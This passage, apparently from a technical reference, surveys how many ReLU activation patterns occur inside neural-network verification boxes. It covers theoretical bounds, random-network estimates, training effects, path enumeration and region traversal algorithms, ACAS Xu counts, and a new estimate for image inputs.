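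Telgarsky's mirror map has both steep slopes and a well-placed threshold, because the slope of the pre-activation doubles with each layer and every tent passes through the threshold of 1/2. Hanin and Rolnick's earlier paper, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), describes near-maximal networks as numerically unstable, since a small random change to the weights and biases removes most of their regions. So the "sufficiently small" changes that the regions of Montúfar and colleagues survive may have to be very small.

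With d inputs, a region's corners inside the input space are points where the pre-activations of d neurons are all zero. There are about N^d/d! ways to choose those neurons, and if gradients are moderate, each choice produces only a few such points on average. Hanin and Rolnick also give a rough argument that depth should not matter in wide networks. With the usual starting variance, the gradients of the pre-activations have the same covariance in every layer, so a neuron in the tenth layer should add as many regions on average as one in the first. They therefore predict about N^d/d! regions over the whole input space. Most of their experiments test this prediction, which is separate from Theorem 5.

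### Estimates without an unknown constant

For networks with one input, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) proved in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that the expected number of breakpoints divided by the number of neurons, N, tends to 1 as all the layers become infinitely wide. In that limit, each neuron contributes one breakpoint on average over the whole line, regardless of its layer.

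Özkan and Hirsch (2026), in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, start from finite networks with normally distributed weights and biases. They find that a neuron in layer ℓ switches on average

(1/π)·[arctan(b√(B/A)) − arctan(a√(B/A))]

times between a and b, where A and B measure how much the neuron's value at zero and its slope vary from one random network to another. The formula is exact for the first layer and approximate for later ones. If all the variances are 1, the first layer has A = B = 1. Each later layer halves both numbers, because a ReLU transmits only half of the variation, and then the new bias adds 1 to A. Between −1 and 1, a neuron therefore switches 1/2 times on average in the first layer, 1/3 in the second and 0.23 in the third. Simulations agree closely:

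| Hidden layers | Predicted regions from −1 to 1 | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 129.00 | 129.15 |
| 64, 64 | 54.33 | 53.92 |
| 128, 64 | 86.33 | 86.17 |
| 64, 128 | 75.67 | 74.71 |
| 64, 64, 64 | 69.06 | 68.72 |

This formula applies to intervals of any length. For the single layer of 256 neurons, the interval from −0.01 to 0.01 contains 1.6 switches on average, so it has about 2.6 patterns. With two or more inputs, Özkan and Hirsch's method gives the average area of the boundaries between regions. That area does not determine the number of regions, which also depends on how the boundaries cross.

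Wang (2022), in *Estimation and Comparison of Linear Regions for ReLU Networks*, closely bounded the average number of linear regions for networks with two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons. The result requires at least as many inputs as neurons in either layer, and weights and biases that are independent and symmetric around zero. The upper bound equals the average number of activation regions, by a symmetry argument.

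A network with two inputs and two layers of two neurons has 16 possible patterns, of which at most 11 can occur by Huchette and colleagues' count. Where both first-layer neurons are on, their outputs can be any pair of positive numbers. The second layer cuts the plane of outputs with two random lines. Together with the two axes, these make four lines in general position, which divide the plane into 11 regions. By symmetry, each quadrant contains 11/4 = 2.75 regions on average. In each of the two cases where just one first-layer neuron is on, the same argument on a line gives 4/2 = 2 regions on average. Where both are off, there is only 1. Adding the four cases gives an average of 1 + 2 + 2 + 2.75 = 7.75 patterns.

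The same calculation for two layers of ten neurons, with ten or more inputs, gives an average of about 177,000 patterns, or 17% of all 1,048,576 combinations. Random networks have few patterns when the number of inputs is small compared with the number of neurons but, as this example shows, not in general.

Wang also found that depth can reduce the count in narrow networks. If every layer has a single neuron, the average number of linear regions is at most 1 + 2·(3/4)^(L−1), which is 1.15 for ten layers. The average is so low because one neuron that stays off makes everything after it constant. Wang then drew 5,000 random networks for each of several ways to arrange ten neurons with seven inputs. Shallower arrangements had more regions, and many networks with five layers of two neurons had only one. Hanin and Rolnick's argument about depth assumes wide layers, so these results do not contradict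 it. Huchette and colleagues note that shallow networks sometimes had slightly more regions even in Hanin and Rolnick's own experiments.

### Planes through the space of images

Hanin and Rolnick's best-known measurements use MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained fully connected networks of several shapes for 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and counted the activation regions on infinite two-dimensional planes, each passing through the origin and two random training images. They averaged the counts over five planes in each of ten training runs.

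They counted the regions exactly by adding the neurons one at a time. A neuron splits an existing region in two if its pre-activation has different signs at different corners of the region.

At initialization the networks had about N²/2 regions on a plane, as the formula N^d/d! predicts for d = 2. For a network with three layers of 20 neurons (N = 60), this is about 1,800 regions. The number changed little during training, falling slightly and then recovering.

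These counts are for a plane, not the full 784-dimensional input space, and the two can differ greatly. For example, a single layer of 60 neurons in general position with 784 inputs realizes all 2^60 patterns, more than 10^18, but a typical plane through the input space meets only 1 + 60 + 1,770 = 1,831 of them. A count of 1,800 on a plane is therefore compatible with nearly any number of patterns in the full space. Theorem 5 does not narrow the range, because with fewer neurons (60) than inputs (784) its bound is 2^60.

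The planes were also infinite, which matters because the starting biases had a standard deviation of only 0.001. Multiplying all the biases by the same number stretches or shrinks the whole arrangement without changing the number of regions, so the scale of the biases doesn't affect a count over an infinite plane. It can heavily affect a count in a box of fixed size.

### Tasks that should need more regions

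Digit recognition might be too easy to require many regions. To test this, Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 neurons on data that the networks would have to memorize.

One experiment trained networks on MNIST with a share of the labels replaced by random ones, then counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines per network and 40 training runs. The predicted count was about 96, or one region per neuron. Networks that had more random labels to memorize had more regions, but the number never changed by more than a small factor.

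In another experiment, the inputs were random points in the plane with random yes-or-no labels. Because the input space is two-dimensional, these counts cover all of it. The predicted number of regions was 96²/2 = 4,608. The number of regions rose over 2,000 epochs, and it rose more when there were more points to memorize, until the task became too hard and the networks failed to learn. Changing the learning rate or starting weights made little difference, and no learning rate produced more than a small multiple of the initial number.

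Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, repeated this kind of experiment with the same three layers of 32 neurons but trained for up to 50,000 epochs. They counted every region in the square where both inputs range from −1 to 1, so their figures are values of R(B) for a box, though a large one that holds all the training data:

| Training points | Regions at the start | After 1,000 epochs | After 50,000 epochs |
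|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,151 | 1,784 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 2,730 | 4,229 |
| 1,000 | 1,153 | 2,233 | 3,152 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,360 | 1,925 |
| 5,000 | 1,151 | 97 | 621 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 44 | 41 |

With 500 points, the number of regions nearly quadrupled. With 10,000, it fell by more than 96%, and the network did not form a useful decision boundary (the border between the inputs it assigns to different classes). This looks like the failure that Hanin and Rolnick saw on their hardest task. With a different initialization or optimizer, the counts changed but still collapsed. With 5,000 points, the three variants had 452, 579 and 962 regions after 10,000 epochs.

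With three inputs, the same architecture started with about 12,657 regions. After 100 epochs, it had 12,209 when trained on 10,000 points and 6,163 when trained on 100,000. In both the two-input and three-input experiments, the initial counts for the five runs in each average differ by only a few regions. That would be odd if each run started with its own random weights, so the figures may understate how much networks vary.

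Qi and colleagues also tried to train networks to learn functions with a known number of linear pieces. For one input and three hidden layers, the product bound requires at least 5 neurons for a function with 16 pieces. The smallest networks that learned such a function to within 0.02 had 144 neurons. No network learned a function with 24 or 32 pieces, even with 192 neurons, the largest size tried. The bound only rules out networks with fewer than 5 neurons, and 5 may not be enough for these particular functions. Still, a gap this large suggests that training rarely finds the compact, highly folded solutions that depth makes possible.

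### Where training puts the regions

The number of regions near a particular input can change a lot even when the total stays stable. The local number matters for verification because a verification box usually surrounds one input. *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) distinguished the number of regions near a data point from the number in the entire input space. More recent work has tracked the local number during training.

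Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, placed small, randomly oriented shapes around data points and counted the neurons whose pre-activations had different signs at different corners of a shape. In many networks this count fell, rose, and then fell again, often long after the network had fitted its training data. In a network with four layers of 200 neurons, trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps, the final fall began after about 10,000 steps. Pictures of a plane through three training images show the boundaries between activation regions gathering around the decision boundary during that fall.

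This measure counts neurons that actually switch near the data point, so it is more like n, the number of unstable neurons, than a pattern count. Unlike n, it leaves out falsely unstable neurons and can miss a neuron that switches only between the corners. The number of patterns these neurons make depends on how their switching surfaces cross.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, define the density of boundaries more formally, as the average boundary area per unit volume around each data point when a little random noise is added to the biases. Each neuron that affects the output contributes roughly the size of its gradient times the probability density of its bias at the level where it would switch. The same product limits the number of switches along a line. On MNIST, they also saw the boundary density fall late in training, while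 the network became harder to fool with small changes to the input. They relate the boundary density to the size of the weights, but how it changes during training remains an open problem. *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics* (2025) likewise reports that complexity near the training data keeps falling after the training loss has levelled off.

Özkan and Hirsch measured the shift with exact counts along straight lines. They trained networks with two layers of 64 neurons to tell malignant from benign breast tumours, using 30 measurements per case. They then counted switches on segments between cases that they had kept out of training. The averages cover ten ways of dividing the data and five starting networks for each:

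| Segment between | Change in switches after training |
|---|---|
| Two malignant cases | −24.1% |
| Two benign cases | −22.5% |
| A malignant and a benign case | +18.6% |
| Two random points unrelated to the data | −4.3% |

Before training, the formula predicted 47.1 switches between malignant cases and 71.0 between cases of different classes, and the measured averages were 46.5 and 70.6. In networks with three layers, the changes were largest in the last layer, where the number of switches on segments between malignant cases fell by 48.5%. These results come from one small dataset, and a segment between two patients is much longer than a typical verification box. But the direction of the changes agrees with the work on images. After training, boxes well inside a class should tend to contain fewer switches, and boxes that straddle the decision boundary should tend to contain more.

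The shortage of regions near the data is not inevitable. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) treats it as a weakness and introduces a penalty that encourages the network to form more regions there early in training.

Gaines and Bi (2026) prove in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* that, for almost all weights, the regions of a network with d inputs have at most 2d neighbours on average, regardless of width or depth. With two inputs, the average is at most four, even if the network has thousands of neurons. In their experiments, regions that contain data points had more neighbours on average than other regions. A data point may therefore lie in a region with many sides, each leading to a different pattern, even where boundaries are sparse.

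## How many patterns have been counted inside verification boxes?

Exact counts exist for verification boxes with few inputs. The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Most of its boxes realize between a hundred and 1.3 million of the 2^300 conceivable patterns. Such counts come from either path enumeration or region traversal. Path enumeration pushes the whole box through the network and splits it wherever a neuron's input can be positive or negative. Region traversal starts in one activation region and moves from neighbour to neighbour until it finds no new regions.

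### Path enumeration

Bak, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Geometric Path Enumeration for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks*, describe the method as running the network on sets instead of points. The algorithm keeps a list of sets, which at first contains only the input box, and repeats these steps:

1. Take a set from the list. If it has just entered a new layer, apply that layer's weights and biases to it.
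2. Find out which signs the next neuron's pre-activation takes over the set.
3. If the pre-activation is never negative, leave the set alone. If it is never positive, replace that neuron's value by zero throughout the set.
4. If both signs occur, cut the set along the neuron's switching surface. Keep one half as it is, set the neuron's value to zero in the other half, and put both on the list.
5. When a set has passed the last layer, count one path and compare the set with the unsafe outputs.

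The earlier four-neuron network has pre-activations x₁, x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1.5 and ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) − 0.5, and both inputs range from −1 to 1. The first neuron cuts this box in two, and the second cuts each half, which makes four sets. The third neuron can switch only where both inputs are positive, so it cuts one of the four and leaves five. The fourth cuts three of those five, which makes eight. The algorithm checks signs 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 = 12 times and builds no set for the eight sign combinations that never occur.

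The algorithm cuts a set only when both signs occur, so neither half is empty. Every set on the list therefore leads to at least one realized pattern, and the final number of sets is R(B). *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (Yang, Tran and colleagues, 2020) equates the number of output sets with the number of linear regions. Strictly, the sets correspond to activation regions, because the algorithm cuts wherever a ReLU switches.

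The amount of computation depends on how the program represents a set. Bak and colleagues use star sets, which have the form c + Gα, where c is a vector, G is a matrix and α ranges over a polytope P. Initially, α is the input and P is the input box. A layer's weights and biases change c and G, and switching a neuron off sets one row of each to zero. A cut adds one linear inequality to P. P therefore remains the part of the input box that leads to the choices made so far, so finding the range of a pre-activation takes two linear programs with only d variables each.

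Each of the R(B) final sets passes all N neurons, so the total is at most 2 × N × R(B) linear programs. For 300 neurons and 484,555 patterns, that would be 291 million. Bak and colleagues avoid many of them with three shortcuts:

- Each set carries one sample point. The sign of a neuron at that point certainly occurs, so a single linear program can settle whether the other sign does too.
- Each set also carries a zonotope, a simpler shape that encloses it. Finding a zonotope's range takes only a sum, and if that range has one sign, no linear program is necessary.
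- A neuron that cannot switch in a set cannot switch in any part of it either. Checking all the neurons of a layer before cutting therefore saves repeating the same check in every piece.

These shortcuts leave the number of paths unchanged. Bak and colleagues call that number the most important factor outside their control.

Yang and colleagues check corners instead of solving linear programs. If a polytope has corners on both sides of a switching surface, the surface cuts it. To find the corners of the two pieces, the algorithm maintains a "face lattice", a record of every corner, edge and higher-dimensional face and which contain which. This suits boxes with few inputs, because a five-dimensional box has only 32 corners while a box around a 784-pixel image has 2^784.

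If the algorithm finishes each layer for all sets before it starts the next, it has to hold a large share of the sets in memory at once. A depth-first version follows one set to the output before returning to the others, so at most one set per neuron is waiting at any time. It can also stop as soon as a set reaches an unsafe output, in which case the number of paths explored is only a lower bound on R(B).

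### Region traversal

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues, 2021) describes an algorithm that starts from a single input and computes its pattern. In a network with one hidden layer, the algorithm then reverses one neuron's inequality at a time and uses a linear program to test whether any input in the box satisfies the new list of inequalities. If one does, the new list defines a neighbouring region, which the algorithm adds to a queue. The search ends when the queue is empty.

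The hyperplanes of most neurons may miss a small box, and flipping those neurons would lead outside it. The algorithm therefore first finds the T neurons whose hyperplanes cut the box and flips only those. Xu and colleagues give 2^T as the worst case. But the search only tests patterns one flip away from a realized one, so it also runs at most T × R(B) tests, which is much smaller than 2^T if few patterns occur.

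In a deeper network, flipping a neuron changes the formulas of the neurons after it. Xu and colleagues therefore nest the search. They traverse the first layer's regions, and inside each of them they traverse the regions that the second layer creates, and so on. They prove that this visits every region that overlaps the box. Vincent and Schwager (2022), in *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, instead cross directly between regions of the full network, using a theorem that determines which activations change at each boundary.

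Some methods can miscount patterns when neurons share a switching surface. In the toy network of Bunel and colleagues, both neurons switch on the same line, so if only one is flipped, the only inputs that fit the new pattern are those on the line. Xu and colleagues' test accepts such a set because it allows pre-activations of exactly zero, so it would report four patterns where R(B) is 2. A stricter test that required positive area would reject both single flips, and the search would never leave the first region. Path enumeration counts correctly here because, after the first cut, the second neuron has only one sign in each half.

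Region traversal must record which regions it has visited. Vincent and Schwager point out that a list of on and off states is enough for this, and that all other data about a finished region can be moved to external storage. At 300 bits per region, a record of 484,555 regions takes about 18 megabytes. They also stress that their search can return an unsafe region as soon as it finds one, whereas layer-by-layer methods produce nothing usable until the end. Depth-first path enumeration can also stop early.

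Both papers include small counts that we can compare with the formulas from earlier sections:

| Network with two inputs | Regions counted | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| One layer of 20, trained | 91 in the square from −1 to 1 | Maximum 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 |
| Layers of 10 and 5, trained | 41 in a bounded region | Product bound 56 × 16 = 896 |
| Two layers of 10, random weights | 166 | Random-network estimate 20²/2 = 200 |

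Xu and colleagues marked out a smaller box inside the square. The same 20 neurons that divide the square into 91 regions divide the box into only eight.

### Sampling, and why exact counting is hard

It takes less computation to run the network on many random inputs and record the patterns that appear. Ignoring inputs that fall exactly on a switching surface, every recorded pattern occurs in the box, so the number of distinct patterns is a lower bound on R(B). It is not an estimate of R(B), because we can't tell from the sample how many regions it missed. Even if a box had 484,555 regions of equal size, a million random inputs would miss about 13% of them on average. Real regions vary in size, and almost any sample can miss very thin ones. Xu and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier methods that moved between regions by random local search.

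Counting activation regions exactly is #P-hard even for one hidden layer. Stargalla and colleagues also show that the problem is in #P, the class of problems that count solutions a computer can check quickly (here, activation patterns), which makes it #P-complete.

The hardness comes from a graph problem that Nathan Linial analysed in 1986. Each numbered node i of a graph gets an input xᵢ, and each edge between nodes i and j gets a neuron with pre-activation xᵢ − xⱼ. An "on" neuron represents an arrow from i to j, and an "off" neuron represents an arrow from j to i. Every arrow then runs from a larger input to a smaller one, so the arrows can't form a loop. Any loop-free choice of arrows also corresponds to some ordering of the inputs, so the number of patterns equals the number of ways to direct the edges without making a loop.

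For a triangle, the pre-activations are x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₃ and x₃ − x₁. They add to zero, so they cannot all be positive or all negative, and six of the eight patterns occur. For large graphs, no known algorithm counts the loop-free choices of edge directions in polynomial time. All the biases in this network are zero, so every region extends to the origin and has a part inside any box centred there. Counting R(B) for such a box is therefore as hard as counting over the whole input space.

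The approximation result mentioned earlier applies to linear regions defined solely by the function the network computes, not to activation patterns. For a single hidden layer, Stargalla and colleagues leave open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the count to within a polynomial factor. Vincent and Schwager report that no method has been shown to estimate the number of regions accurately without listing them.

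These hardness results apply only when the number of inputs can grow. If the numbers of inputs and layers are fixed, the product bound grows only polynomially with layer width, though for five inputs and six layers the polynomial has degree 30. Path enumeration solves at most 2N small linear programs per pattern, so its running time is also polynomial. The time it takes to count a low-dimensional network's patterns depends mainly on how many there are.

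### ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. Its designers computed a lookup table of about 2 gigabytes, then trained 45 neural networks to approximate it in 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two more quantities, each limited to a few fixed values, determine which network to use, and a name such as "network 4-2" identifies the pair of values. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs.

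Because the networks only approximate the table, researchers check them against ten safety properties. Each property pairs one or more input boxes with a requirement on the scores. Property 3, for example, requires a turn advisory when the two aircraft approach head-on.

For network 4-2 on property 2, Bak and colleagues enumerated 484,555 paths in about 11 minutes on a single processor thread. For network 3-3 on property 9, they found 338,600 paths, the same number reported by an older tool, NNV.

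*Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) reproduces both numbers with a third implementation and reports counts for nearly all the other combinations of network and property. The implementation computes the complete set of outputs before it checks the property, so the counts are complete even for networks that violate it.

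On property 2, 33 of the 36 networks finished within the limit of 48 hours, with between 81,364 and 1,003,886 output sets. Properties 1 and 2 have the same input box and differ only in their requirements, so their counts should match, and they do for all 33 networks. The verdicts differ: all 33 networks satisfy property 1, but 31 of them violate property 2. The three networks that ran out of time on property 2 did finish on property 1, with 910,575, 984,701 and 1,296,311 sets. This fills the gaps for property 2:

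| Input box | Networks | Fewest patterns | Median | Most patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties 1 and 2 | 45 | 39,835 | 341,669 | 1,296,311 |
| Property 3 | 42 | 107 | about 2,000 | 71,930 |
| Property 4 | 42 | 157 | about 1,500 | 19,142 |

(One entry for property 3 looks like a copying error. Network 5-7 has the same count as network 5-8, 2,406, although its run took 5 seconds instead of 134. Correcting it would barely change the median.)

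These figures are probably very close to the true pattern counts. The agreement among the three programs is good evidence against programming mistakes, but not against a weakness in star sets, the method they all use. Bak and colleagues also did not account for floating-point rounding, which could create or remove extremely thin regions. They report that network 3-3 satisfies property 9, while Antal and colleagues report that it violates the property. Both found 338,600 sets, so the disagreement concerns the test on the outputs.

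Region traversal gives less complete information because it usually stops at the first violation. Xu and colleagues ran it on properties 2, 3 and 4. On properties 3 and 4, it found every violation in the first region it visited. On property 2, it identified most of the violating networks after visiting 10,000 regions, a small fraction of the total Antal and colleagues found for each of these boxes.

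### One network, different boxes

Since the same networks appear under several properties, we can see how much the count depends on the box:

| Network | Properties 1 and 2 | Property 3 | Property 4 | Another property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-1 | 39,835 | 71,930 | 19,142 | 59,734 (property 5) |
| 3-3 | 341,669 | 7,935 | 1,201 | 338,600 (property 9) |
| 3-7 | 475,299 | 107 | 862 | |
| 4-5 | 457,447 | 361 | 1,255 | 41,088 (property 10) |

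Network 3-7 has more than 4,000 times as many patterns in the first box as in the box for property 3. The weights and the number of inputs are the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference.

A box inside another cannot have more patterns than the larger box, because every pattern it realizes also occurs there. No such rule applies to boxes in different places. Network 1-1 has nearly twice as many patterns in the box for property 3 as in the box for properties 1 and 2, while the other three networks in the table have far fewer in the box for property 3. The number of patterns therefore depends on the box's location as well as its size, and the effect differs between networks.

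The box for property 7 is the largest possible, since it covers the entire input space of network 1-9. Bak and colleagues explored hundreds of millions of paths there before finding a violation. The search then stopped, so the full count is unknown but must be at least that high. The same network has 135,645 patterns on the box for property 1, which is less than a thousandth as many.

### Three ceilings for the same network

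Network 4-2 on property 2 illustrates how the different estimates compare:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of 300 neurons | 2^300 | 2.0 × 10^90 |
| Product bound, six layers of 50 | 2,369,936^6 | 1.8 × 10^38 |
| Random-network estimate | 300^5 / 5! | 2.0 × 10^10 |
| Patterns counted in the box | | 484,555 |

The product bound is lower than 2^300 because the network has only five inputs, so a layer of 50 neurons can cut a region into at most 2,369,936 pieces instead of 2^50. Across all layers, this accounts for 52 of the 85 orders of magnitude between 2^300 and the actual count.

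The product bound still assumes that every layer could cut every existing region into the maximum number of pieces. The random-network estimate is another 28 orders of magnitude lower because it treats the 300 neurons as if they formed a single layer. This estimate is a heuristic for random weights, so a trained network could exceed it. The partial count for property 7 is 20 to 100 times lower than the estimate, which is compatible with it, but a complete count could be higher than the estimate.

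The remaining factor is about 42,000. Most of it is probably because the estimate covers the whole input space, while the box for property 2 is only a small part of that space. For network 1-9, restricting the inputs to that box reduces the count by a factor of more than a thousand. Training may also contribute, but its effect cannot be isolated without matching counts for the same networks before training, which are not available.

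The figure of 2^300 also overstates the ceiling a verifier would use, which is 2^n for the n neurons that are unstable in the box. The enumeration papers do not report n for these boxes, but it must be at least 19, because 18 neurons can produce only 262,144 patterns, fewer than were counted. As an illustration, if 120 neurons were unstable, 20 in each layer, the ceiling would be 1.3 × 10^36, the product bound 1.0 × 10^26 and the random-network estimate 2.1 × 10^8. Stable neurons would then explain 54 of the 85 orders of magnitude between 2^300 and the actual count, leaving geometry to explain the rest, and the actual count would be only about 430 times lower than the random-network estimate. The share of the gap attributed to the small number of inputs therefore depends on whether one counts all the neurons or only the unstable ones.

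### Other control networks

Published counts for other control networks are less detailed. Vincent and Schwager say that networks with only a few hundred neurons can have 10^5 to 10^6 regions in an input set. This matches the ACAS Xu counts for properties 1 and 2, but most of the boxes for properties 3 and 4 have far fewer. Vincent and Schwager also analysed TaxiNet, which steers an aircraft along a runway using camera images. Their model of the complete system, including the aircraft's motion, has about 10^5 regions, which they say is a hundred times as many as in the piecewise linear systems that other methods had handled.

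Antal and colleagues ran path enumeration on eight networks that keep a drone hovering at a chosen height, with two properties per network. They published running times but no counts. Enumeration finished in less than an hour in 12 of the 16 cases, including five that took less than a second. In the other four, it was still running after 48 hours. All eight networks have only two or three hidden layers, so a network with few layers can still be hard to enumerate.

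Bak and colleagues also tried their program on image networks with thousands of neurons and hundreds of inputs. It succeeded when the allowed change to each input was small enough, but they concluded that path enumeration is the wrong approach for such networks, because the number of paths soon becomes too large to list.

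## Does the gap survive when the input is an image?

The gap probably survives, but the small number of inputs can no longer explain it. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, often more than the number of unstable neurons, and every bound based on the input dimension is then 2^n or close to it. A small box can still limit the count, because small changes to the pixels may be able to push any one neuron across zero but not all of them at once. For a random first layer with 100 unstable neurons, a rough calculation gives about 2^42 patterns, which is a tiny fraction of 2^100 but still far too many to list. Measured counts exist only for very small image networks.

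### Why the earlier bounds stop working

With d inputs, no more than d switching surfaces can meet at a point, which keeps the count low when d is small. With 784 inputs and 100 neurons, the sum C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) includes every subset of the neurons, so it equals 2^n. Even when neurons outnumber pixels, the limit barely lowers the bound. For 1,000 unstable neurons, it leaves out only the subsets with more than 784 members, a negligible share of the total. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem on random networks also gives 2^N for N neurons when there are at least N inputs.

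Real digits have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, but d is still 784 because the box contains every combination of small pixel changes, most of which look like noise.

Depth lowers the maximum when there are many inputs and raises it when there are few. For two hidden layers of n₁ and n₂ neurons, with at least as many inputs as either layer has neurons, the bound of Serra and colleagues becomes C(N, 0) + … + C(N, n₁), where N = n₁ + n₂. For two layers of 50 neurons, this is 54% of 2^100. They also prove that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, several equal layers have a lower maximum than a single layer with the same total, and the ratio tends to zero as layers are added. But the maximum for deep networks is still at least on the order of 2^(2N/3).

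A box around an image may still contain fewer than 2^n patterns. For a single layer, it contains all 2^n only if all n pre-activations are zero at a single input in the box. Whether such an input exists depends on how far the switching surfaces are from the image relative to the size of the box, and the bounds above account for neither.

### An estimate for a random first layer

The following estimate is this reference's own, and no experiment has tested it. It assumes that the first layer's weights are drawn independently from one normal distribution and that the layer has far fewer unstable neurons than inputs. Under these assumptions, the unstable neurons' weight vectors are nearly orthogonal. The box allows each pixel of an image x₀ to change by at most ε.

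For neuron i, let zᵢ be the pre-activation at x₀ and define

cᵢ = |zᵢ| / (ε × sum of the absolute weights).

The denominator is the largest change in the pre-activation that the box allows, so the neuron is unstable exactly when cᵢ is below 1. A neuron with cᵢ = 0.1 switches after a small change to the image, while one with cᵢ = 0.9 switches only if nearly every pixel moves almost as far as the box allows in the right direction.

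We can also ask whether the surfaces of a group of neurons share a point in the box. If the box were a ball and the weight vectors were exactly orthogonal, we could use Pythagoras' theorem, because the squared distance from x₀ to the nearest shared point would be the sum of the squared distances to the separate surfaces.

For a box, the answer comes from linear-programming duality. A change δ to the image puts the whole group at zero if wᵢ·δ = −zᵢ for every neuron in it. Duality says that the box contains such a δ exactly if, for every choice of multipliers λᵢ,

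−Σ λᵢzᵢ ≤ ε × (sum of the absolute entries of Σ λᵢwᵢ).

With normal weights, each entry of Σ λᵢwᵢ is itself normal, with a standard deviation proportional to √(Σ λᵢ²). Adding up the absolute values of hundreds of such entries gives nearly the same total as for a single neuron, multiplied by √(Σ λᵢ²). After division by that single-neuron total, the left side is at most Σ |λᵢ|cᵢ and the right side is √(Σ λᵢ²). The condition is hardest to meet when the multipliers are proportional to the cᵢ, and it then becomes

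Σ cᵢ² ≤ 1.

By the crossing rule, the pattern count is roughly the number of subsets that satisfy this inequality.

The number of patterns depends heavily on the values of cᵢ, even when the numbers of inputs and unstable neurons are fixed. With 100 unstable neurons and every cᵢ equal to 0.75, no two surfaces meet in the box, so the box has 101 patterns. If every cᵢ is 0.05 instead, their squares add up to 0.25, so all the surfaces share a point and all 2^100 patterns occur.

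An even spread between 0 and 1 is a reasonable guess for a small box. The unstable neurons are then those whose pre-activations fall in a narrow band around zero, and a smooth distribution is nearly flat over a narrow band. With 100 neurons at 0.005, 0.015, and so on up to 0.995, the squares of the 31 smallest values add up to 0.993. Those 31 surfaces share a point in the box, and around it every combination of the 31 neurons occurs. So there are at least about 2^31 patterns, or 2.1 billion. (For 784 inputs, a correction for the finite number of pixels lowers the threshold from 1 to about 0.94 for a group this large, which would leave 30 neurons instead of 31.)

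For an upper limit, give each subset the weight e^(t(1 − Σcᵢ²)), for some positive number t. Every subset that satisfies the inequality has a weight of at least 1, so there cannot be more of them than the total weight of all subsets, which is

e^t × (1 + e^(−tc₁²)) × … × (1 + e^(−tc₁₀₀²)).

This is a Chernoff-type bound. It is lowest at t ≈ 10.5, where it equals about 2^45. A saddle-point approximation, which estimates the number of subsets instead of bounding it, gives about 2^42. The same calculations for other numbers of neurons give:

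| Unstable neurons | Ceiling | At least about | Estimate | At most about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2^50 | 2^19 | 2^26 | 2^29 |
| 100 | 2^100 | 2^31 | 2^42 | 2^45 |
| 200 | 2^200 | 2^49 | 2^68 | 2^72 |

The exponent grows in proportion to n^(2/3), where n is the number of unstable neurons, so doubling n multiplies the exponent by about 1.6 instead of 2. The gap therefore widens with n, but the count still grows faster than any fixed power of n.

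Enumerating the patterns would be impractical even at the low end. Bak and colleagues enumerated 484,555 paths in 11 minutes on ACAS Xu. At that rate, 2^31 patterns would take 34 days and 2^42 would take 190 years. The actual times would be longer, because 784 inputs require larger linear programs.

Random sampling would reveal almost none of these patterns. If every pixel changes at random within the box, most of the changes cancel out in each neuron's weighted sum. With 784 inputs, the standard deviation of the change in the pre-activation is only 2.6% of the maximum possible change, so a neuron with cᵢ = 0.13 is five standard deviations from switching. Across a million random inputs, only about a dozen of the 100 neurons would ever switch, so the samples would show at most a few thousand patterns out of billions or trillions. A low count from random samples around an image is therefore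 very weak evidence that the box has few patterns.

### How correlated weights and later layers change the estimate

Trained neurons often respond to similar features, so their weight vectors are not orthogonal. This correlation can raise or lower the count. For two neurons with cᵢ = 0.6 each and uncorrelated weights, the sum of squares is 0.72 and their surfaces meet in the box. If the correlation is 0.5 and both neurons have the same sign at x₀, the corresponding figure falls to 0.48, because a change that moves one towards zero also moves the other towards zero. If the correlation is the same but the signs are opposite, the figure rises to 1.44 and the surfaces no longer meet in the box.

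Strong correlation across the whole layer can bring back the low-dimensional bound. Serra and colleagues prove that the number of regions is at most C(n, 0) + … + C(n, r), where r is the rank of the weight matrix, the number of independent directions among the weight vectors. For 100 neurons, a rank of 5 allows at most about 79 million patterns. A rank of 10 allows 1.9 × 10^13, or about 2^44, which is more than the estimate for independent weights. The bound is therefore useful only if the weight vectors span a handful of directions. This low-rank bound does not apply to a matrix that is only close to low rank, although such a matrix may behave similarly in a small box.

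Sparse weights have the opposite effect. If two neurons depend on different pixels, changing pixel values within the box can set either neuron to zero without affecting the other. If no two neurons share a pixel, every activation pattern of the n unstable neurons occurs.

This matters for convolutional networks, where each first-layer neuron depends on only a small patch of the image. A 32 × 32 image holds 64 non-overlapping 4 × 4 patches. If each patch is the input to at least one unstable neuron, the first layer realizes at least 2^64 patterns. This lower bound does not assume random weights. The estimate above could therefore be far too low for convolutional networks.

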